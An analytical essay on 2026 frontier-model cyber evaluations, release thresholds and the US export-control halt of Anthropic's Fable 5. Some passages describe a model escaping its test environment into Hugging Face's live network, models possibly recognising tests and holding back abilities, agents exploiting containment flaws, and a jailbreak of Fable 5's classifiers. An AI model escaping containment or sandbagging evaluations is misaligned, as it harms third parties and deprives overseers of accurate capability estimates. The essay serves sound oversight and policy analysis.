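The figures for the newest models are much less certain. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once the testers lifted the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, testers cannot tell at what task length its reliability would drop below 80%. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A low limit makes the calculation possible but understates what the models can do.

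### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's public cyber results for 2026 come mainly from assessments of open Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. De Mooy describes a reported June instruction to stop publishing, but two of these assessments appeared in July. If officials gave that instruction, it evidently did not cover every assessment of Chinese models.

The most recent assessment, conducted jointly with UK AISI, tested Kimi K3. It was published on 23 July and updated on 12 August. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of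 its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July. The results below are percentages with standard errors. Doubling the standard error gives roughly a 95% margin of error.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
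| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

On CAISI's figures, Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, while GPT-5.5 has a small lead at capture-the-flag puzzles that could be luck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration, partly because GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. These results support the sceptics on the puzzles but contradict them on exploits, so which model looks more dangerous depends largely on the task.

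CAISI combines its benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. The method lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so it cannot show that one model is better than another at exploits but worse at puzzles.

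On this scale, GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI also found that open models were closing the gap, which had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In May, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model, also open, about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability.

Small differences between these scores can be misleading. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. CAISI did not explain the change, which is nearly three times the original standard error. The testers may have changed the set-up, which the standard error does not account for.

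### Ability, unprompted behaviour and harm

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones after UK AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network. The result shows that the model can carry out such an attack on instruction, but not that it would attack without being asked or that it could break into a real company.

To learn what a model does unasked, testers need to give it a limited task, leave an opportunity outside the permitted scope, and count how often the model takes it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits (SI is the administration's new name for AI). Actions that an outside attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count as uninstructed. A very capable model may take uninstructed actions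 much less often than a weaker one, so testers need to measure this behaviour separately from capability.

Harm depends on the target as well as the model. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

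The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route. The model has to gain administrative control of the research domain.

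UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. By the Wilson formula, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 76%, but luck cannot explain the difference between the newer models and the older one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

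Zero Energy is stronger evidence about defended systems than The Last Ones, but it has gaps. The network had no human security team, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. They had also misconfigured a router, as happens in real networks too. This let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can get in from outside, and better evidence of what it can do once it is in.

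Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right, though the first should reassure an organisation that leaves its network unmonitored at night less than a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

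All of these tests measure a model working alone. They leave out uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using the model. A model that gets stuck at step 17 on its own might get much further if a human expert helped it past that step. UK AISI did not measure uplift on Zero Energy. In November, CAISI's successor, CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft about evaluating uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

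### How scores go wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The usual sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was for Mythos Preview. Another sign is a score that jumps after a small change to the set-up. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Testers who don't know a new model well can easily miss an effect like this, so a low score from a rushed test is poor evidence of safety.

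Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the answers in training or may find them during the test. NIST reports that CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, an older set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet and one in which another OpenAI model had. The scores alone would not have revealed this. If a model memorised the answers in training, even the transcript may look normal, and a better sign is a high score on public tests and a low one on private tests. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, but on a private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. This is a good argument for keeping some tasks secret, whether or not the rest of the American scheme should be.

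A test saturates when its tasks are too easy to separate the best models. Scores bunch near 100% and the upper error bars become very wide, as they did for UK AISI's time horizons. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. If an agency sets a threshold on a fixed set of tasks, every new model may exceed it within a year.

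A model that recognises a test is harder to detect. It might hold back its abilities or behave more cautiously than it would for a customer, and either would make it look safer. Testers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare its behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same task. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. UK AISI's April and May reports and CAISI's July report do not estimate this effect, so it is unclear how much it affects their scores. It probably matters less when a model finishes the range than when it fails, because finishing shows that the model has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test.

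### Containing the test

Testing a model's ability to break into computers can cause a real break-in. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began in a cyber evaluation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and entered Hugging Face's live network. The evaluation damaged a third party that had not agreed to take part.

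In October NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate such agents. CISA said the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Government testers often use such models, so the advice applies to them as much as to developers.

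The agencies tell testers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" in the controls around them, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes. In Zero Energy, for example, the models used a mistake the designers had made with a router inside the range. A similar mistake in the outer boundary could have given them a way out.

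The practices therefore call for several layers of control. Testers should give an agent access only to what the task requires, run it on machines they discard afterwards, and send any outside traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. They should place decoys outside the permitted area, so that they can tell an agent has escaped if it touches one. They also need a way to stop the agent quickly and a policy of shutting it down if the monitoring fails. Before a restart, they should check that each layer works, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

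UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which also stops a model from looking up answers. This makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can search for documentation and download tools, and most organisations now rely on cloud services that a sealed range may not include. That loss of realism seems acceptable for a model that has shown it can break out of a network, at least until testers have a gateway they trust.

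The recommended practices also include voluntarily reporting control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and sharing details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate. If developers follow this advice, the agencies that test models will learn what the models have done outside tests.

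## Setting the threshold and the waiting period

A cyber score delays a model only through two further choices: a threshold, above which officials treat a model differently, and a waiting period, during which its developer holds it back. The June order leaves the threshold to a classified process, but there are only a few ways to set one, and each goes out of date differently.

### An absolute line

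An absolute threshold is a fixed success rate on a specific task, such as finishing The Last Ones in at least half of attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. The definition has to include the budget because models score higher with a larger one. Officials can tie the threshold to a harm by asking what an attacker could do with a model that meets it. The threshold's meaning then stays the same as models improve, but more of them meet it.

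How soon models cross the threshold depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every *d* months, the best model reaches *k* times today's level after *d* × log₂*k* months. UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. An official who set a threshold at four times the current time horizon that November would have expected it to last 16 months, until March 2027. Three months later, the new estimate would have cut that to about nine months, ending around the end of August 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

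Doubling the threshold delays the point at which models reach it by only the time their capability takes to double. A threshold at eight times today's level would last about 14 months, compared with nine months for one at four times. Testers also can't apply a threshold that lies beyond their hardest tasks, and the longest task in the institute's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours.

### A relative line

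The August framework reportedly uses the phrase "state of the art", a relative threshold that always covers the next leading model, so officials never need to update it. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place on the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of general ability. If each had spent 30 days with government testers, a leading model would have been under review about 60% of the time.

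A relative threshold is not tied to how dangerous a model is. It would keep covering new leading models even if none could hack better than the last, and read strictly, it would not cover a second model that only matched a dangerous leader. Very small differences can also decide which model leads. Claude Fable 5, the model that the government halted in June, scores 161.0 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, while the confidence interval around each score is more than ten points wide. By those figures, Fable 5 was not quite the state of the art when it came out. Epoch's index does not measure cyber capability specifically, but a cyber ranking would have the same problem, and the leader would also depend on the task, as it did when CAISI compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on exploits and puzzles.

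### A screen by training compute

A third option is to base the threshold on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. De Mooy lists the figures lawmakers have chosen: 10²⁶ in the previous federal threshold, in California's SB 1047 and in a current bill in Congress, and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so it can plan for a review months ahead, which the other two thresholds don't allow.

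However, compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. Epoch's table includes compute estimates for some models, and three of those models show how badly a screen based on compute can sort models by capability.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
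| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 | No | No |

Epoch labels the first two compute estimates speculative, and the three index scores are within each other's margins of error. Still, DeepSeek apparently reached about the same level as Grok 4 nine months later, with a fiftieth of the compute. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ would have selected Grok 4 for testing but not the other two models.

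A compute threshold becomes outdated because training methods become more efficient, so a given level of ability needs less compute each year. De Mooy adds that developers can structure their training to stay under the threshold, and that cheap further training can change a model's abilities without taking it over. She would keep compute only as an administrative screen, alongside capability tests and a power to update the criteria. This seems right, but models that the screen wrongly exempts never reach the testers, so nobody corrects the error. Officials who use a compute screen should therefore set the threshold low. They could also replace it with a short capability test that developers run themselves, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

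Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that legislation cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A company would then know it was covered without waiting for a test score, and nobody would have to decide whether a new version counted as a new model. But testers would still need another rule to decide which of a company's models to hold back, and a small developer with a strong model might not be covered. The approach is therefore more useful for deciding which companies must stay in contact with testers than which models must wait.

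### How often luck decides

Any threshold based on test runs will misclassify some models, because a model's score varies by chance. Suppose a model counts as covered if it finishes a range in at least half of its runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of at least *m* successes in *n* independent runs is the sum of C(*n*,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) for *k* from *m* to *n*, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*.

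| True success rate | Chance of scoring 50% or more in 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 45% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A model whose true success rate is 40% belongs below the threshold, but ten runs would place it above the threshold more than a third of the time. A hundred runs would nearly eliminate that error. They would help much less with a model at 45%, because no affordable number of runs can reliably classify models very close to the threshold.

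Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If officials required seven successes in ten instead of five, they would wrongly flag the model with a true success rate of 40% only 5% of the time, but they would miss a model with a true rate of 60% about 62% of the time.

More runs are fairly cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run on one of its ranges with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500. On the harder Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so a hundred would cost about $17,000. Staff time to read the transcripts may cost more. An agency could start with ten runs and pay for another ninety only if the first score is near the threshold.

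The rules also have to cover resubmission. A model with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of scoring under half in ten runs. If its developer could submit three slightly different versions and rely on the lowest score, that chance would rise to 42%. Testers can prevent this by pooling the results of versions that are nearly the same.

How much error officials should accept depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. If it only faces a few more weeks of testing, a false alarm is a nuisance, and it makes sense to set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every capable model. But ten runs are far too few to justify an indefinite restriction.

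### Secret or published criteria

Under the export rules that De Mooy cites, the government published bit lengths and chip performance but kept its ways of assessing the technology classified. She wants officials to do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified.

The comparison is imperfect because an exporter can read a key length off its product's specification, while a developer can learn what its model can do in a cyberattack only by testing it, and officials have good reason to keep their tests secret. A published threshold would therefore need enough detail for a developer to make its own estimate: the kind of network, the success rate, the token budget, the number of runs, and ideally a practice range of similar difficulty. Officials could publish all of this without revealing the real tasks.

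Keeping the threshold secret has some advantages. Officials can change it quickly, and an absolute threshold may need changing within a year. But an agency can also change a public threshold quickly, by publishing the new one on the day it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, sees the officials' freedom as a problem, because a classified threshold gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. Gaming is a more serious concern, since a developer that knows the threshold might tune its model, or the version it submits, to score just below it. But that is mainly a reason for testers to do their own elicitation on the version that will go on sale.

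Secret criteria also affect who takes part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies left out of the August briefing may not opt in because they don't know enough about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favors big companies, because they are the ones that have read the rules, and officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The advantage may be smaller for the threshold than for the procedure, because even the companies that attended reportedly got no clear definition of the state of the art. A voluntary scheme will still cover fewer developers if some can't tell whether it is meant for them.

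The case for publishing the threshold is stronger than the case for keeping it secret. The strongest arguments for secrecy concern the test tasks, and an agency can keep those secret even if it publishes the threshold.

### When the tests start

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules, and customers to prepare for possible delays. But 30 days of testing can delay a launch by less than 30 days if it overlaps with the developer's own checks. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer, spends three weeks on its final checks. Government testing would add nine days to the schedule if it began on the first day of those checks, and 30 if it began after they ended.

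The drawback of starting early is that testers work on a version that may still change. After testing two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, UK AISI concluded that later versions of a model can meaningfully change its estimates even without a new release. Testers who run their tests alongside the developer's checks may therefore clear a weaker model than the one customers get.

A sensible compromise is to run the full tests on a nearly final version and a short repeat on the final one. Ten repeat runs would not detect a small improvement, but they would probably detect a jump from almost never finishing a range to finishing it more than half the time. Only a jump that large would justify more time.

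### Who ends the wait

A waiting period can lapse on a fixed day or last until an official ends it. If it lapses on a fixed day, an agency that tests too slowly loses its chance to finish, so it has a reason to hire enough staff and run the most important tests first. If an official must end it, the testers get all the time they need, but, as with a licence, the developer bears the losses from any delay and the official has little reason to hurry.

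De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, with release as the default when it expires. The review would have to end in one of five decisions: proceed, proceed with conditions, limit deployment, delay for a limited time to gather more evidence, or restrict release under a law that officials must name.

The fixed date has little effect unless the rules also define when the waiting period starts and what can stop it. The natural start is the day testers get working access to the model, so that a developer can't use up the time by giving them a faulty connection. New versions are harder to handle. If every new checkpoint restarted the 30 days, a developer that kept improving its model might never reach the end, and officials would control the release date without ever refusing a release. A short extension to test the changes would avoid that.

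A lapsing period suits closed models better than open ones. If a developer releases a closed model before testing is complete and the testers then find a serious problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, cut off particular users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. A wait before release is therefore most useful for open models, which the August framework reportedly leaves out.

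### What 30 days costs

The 17 models that have led Epoch's index since GPT-4 stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day government review is about 60% as long, so it could apparently take up most of a developer's time in the lead.

The comparison exaggerates the loss. If every leading developer waits the same 30 days, every launch moves back equally and each lead lasts as long as before. A developer loses time in the lead when it waits and its rivals do not, which can easily happen under a voluntary scheme. A model can also lose first place to its own developer's next model. By the release dates in Epoch AI's table, three of the five longest leads since GPT-4 ended this way, all at OpenAI: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 by half a point. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would be moderately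 longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Seven weeks is also a poor measure of a product's commercial life. Customers don't all switch as soon as another model scores slightly higher, and the index covers general ability, while a bank choosing a tool to check its software cares about a narrower set of skills. A month's delay could cost less or more than the comparison suggests, because the comparison doesn't measure revenue.

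### What 30 days buys

The security benefit of a delay depends on what defenders do in the meantime, because government testing does not itself repair software. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies with early access to Mythos reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so the flaws could be repaired before they became public. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate this kind of scanning and the distribution of patches. But under the order, the government's 30 days come before partners get access. If defenders have no access during that month, the delay informs officials but produces no patches. Letting a few trusted partners start at the same time as the government would make the same delay more protective, with some risk of a leak before testers know how dangerous the model is.

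How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI compared two open models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the narrow tasks. The institute puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months and describes it as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare.

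For a small company not chosen as a trusted partner, a 30-day delay to the public release uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the window before open models arrive, if the delay doesn't change their arrival date. A hospital that is a trusted partner loses much less, and may gain time if its attackers would have used the closed model. The delay can therefore help some defenders and hurt others, depending on how many get early access.

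However, when open models arrive may depend on when closed models are released. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, US officials have complained that Chinese developers rely on distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If distillation matters much, delaying a closed model would also delay the open models that imitate it, and the window would shrink less.

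The lag is uncertain. UK AISI based it on two open models and considers the comparison on the ranges weaker evidence than the one on narrow tasks. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter. But neither open model matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and open developers may take longer to do so. Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench is some evidence that they will. It scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

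Delay also helps competitors, because developers of open models, many of them Chinese, do not wait. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A single 30-day wait per model, ending automatically, would not close a gap that large, but an open-ended wait could, as could a series of waits if each one delayed work on the next model.

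An absolute threshold also needs a rule for ending the waiting period once open models pass it. By then attackers can download the capability, and delaying another closed model at the same level mostly keeps it from defenders. Open models can pass a low threshold quickly. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A threshold set in April at a single completion would have been out of date by late July, while one set at half of all attempts would still have separated the two models.

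## How the US government intervened in model releases in 2026

Between April and July 2026, US officials opposed wider access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, ordered a halt to foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. The June order's classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so probably none of these actions were based on a score from it.

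### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the first users. Anthropic reasoned that a model this good at finding and exploiting flaws would endanger critical infrastructure if anyone could use it. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company also briefed the government and worked with the first users to repair vulnerable software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Both articles describe the restriction as Anthropic's own decision.

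Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and administration officials were trying at the time to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. Even so, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how federal agencies might use Mythos Preview.

Later in April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 29 April, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and an anonymous official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the reasons as security and computing power. A capability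 test could inform the security concern but not the concern about computing power, which was presumably that more customers would leave less capacity for the government.

These reports describe opposition rather than a legal order, so Anthropic could apparently have added the organisations lawfully. The consequences of defying the White House are less clear. The government had leverage as both a hostile regulator and a possible customer, but that isn't evidence that officials used it. On 2 June, about five weeks after the reports, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200 organisations, well above the number the White House had opposed. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement. While this remains unknown, the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic needed permission.

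### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5's extra safeguards made it fit for the public, and it went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

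Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic does not say how many of those hours the US government contributed, or whether officials commented on the launch.

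At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The stated worry was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

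Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. A developer that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter would have hurt it much less.

### A flaw in the safeguards

A report about Fable 5's safeguards, rather than a benchmark score, prompted the government to intervene. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies also warned the government. Amazon's discovery would not have changed Fable 5's score on a cyber range, but it made officials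 less confident that ordinary customers couldn't use the model's full abilities.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its first statement said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. At that point, the government had given it only a verbal account and no written evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

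Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while trying to get its product back, so they deserve some caution. Still, anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat them. The stronger argument for the government is that one bypass within three days of launch suggests there may be more, and that the model behind the safeguards was as capable as Mythos 5. On this view, the safeguards' failure matters more than the fact that the first example was harmless. Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

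Officials gave a different account of the dispute. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's response to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

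Kessler's answer means that the government may have relied on more than Amazon's report. It does not show that the letter resulted from a capability test, because the risk of spreading a model depends on its safeguards and users as well as its capability. His answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Perhaps CAISI had assessed something else for BIS, such as what the model could do once someone got past the safeguards, but outsiders cannot know without seeing the assessment.

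Software engineers have a standard way to score the severity of a vulnerability, but there was no equivalent for jailbreaks that either side could appeal to. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gained, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher for ease of use, because the request was so ordinary.

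### Export control applied to a model

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the export rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to see a design that an American colleague can open without one.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Lawfare explains that the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would normally need. Kessler told the House committee that the Commerce Department can also issue such letters without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review licence applications, so they would have reviewed one from Anthropic.

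Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. Section 3(c) of the June order did not prevent these controls because it limits only section 3.

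The most serious legal doubt is whether using a model counts as receiving it. A customer sends Fable 5 a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. BIS also excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code.

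Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

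The letter was also broader than its stated reason. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered foreign nationals of every country. A Canadian hospital with no connection to any intelligence service would have needed a licence. The letter also did not identify a controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of "technology" includes that condition. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that its owner has already distributed widely.

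On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also requests the technical evaluations behind the decision and asks whether other public models had the same capability. The members wanted to know whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before the formal directive, and who would decide when access could return.

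Some arguments support the government's position. Rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, a technique called distillation, so access to a model may give away more of the technology than it seems to. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a controlled item. However, that theory fits Lutnick's letter poorly, because he controlled the models themselves. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the earlier attempt to blacklist Anthropic. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

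The letter therefore looks weakest as applied to ordinary customers, especially in countries that the military-intelligence rule does not name. It looks stronger as applied to foreign employees who handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Courts had little time to consider these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A company with 90 minutes to comply cannot wait for a ruling, so the directive was effective whether or not it was lawful.

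### How access returned

Lutnick partly restored access on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. He wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), organisations listed in an annex no longer needed a licence for themselves or their foreign employees, and Anthropic no longer needed one for its own foreign employees. The licence requirement remained for everyone else, and the letter did not mention Fable 5.

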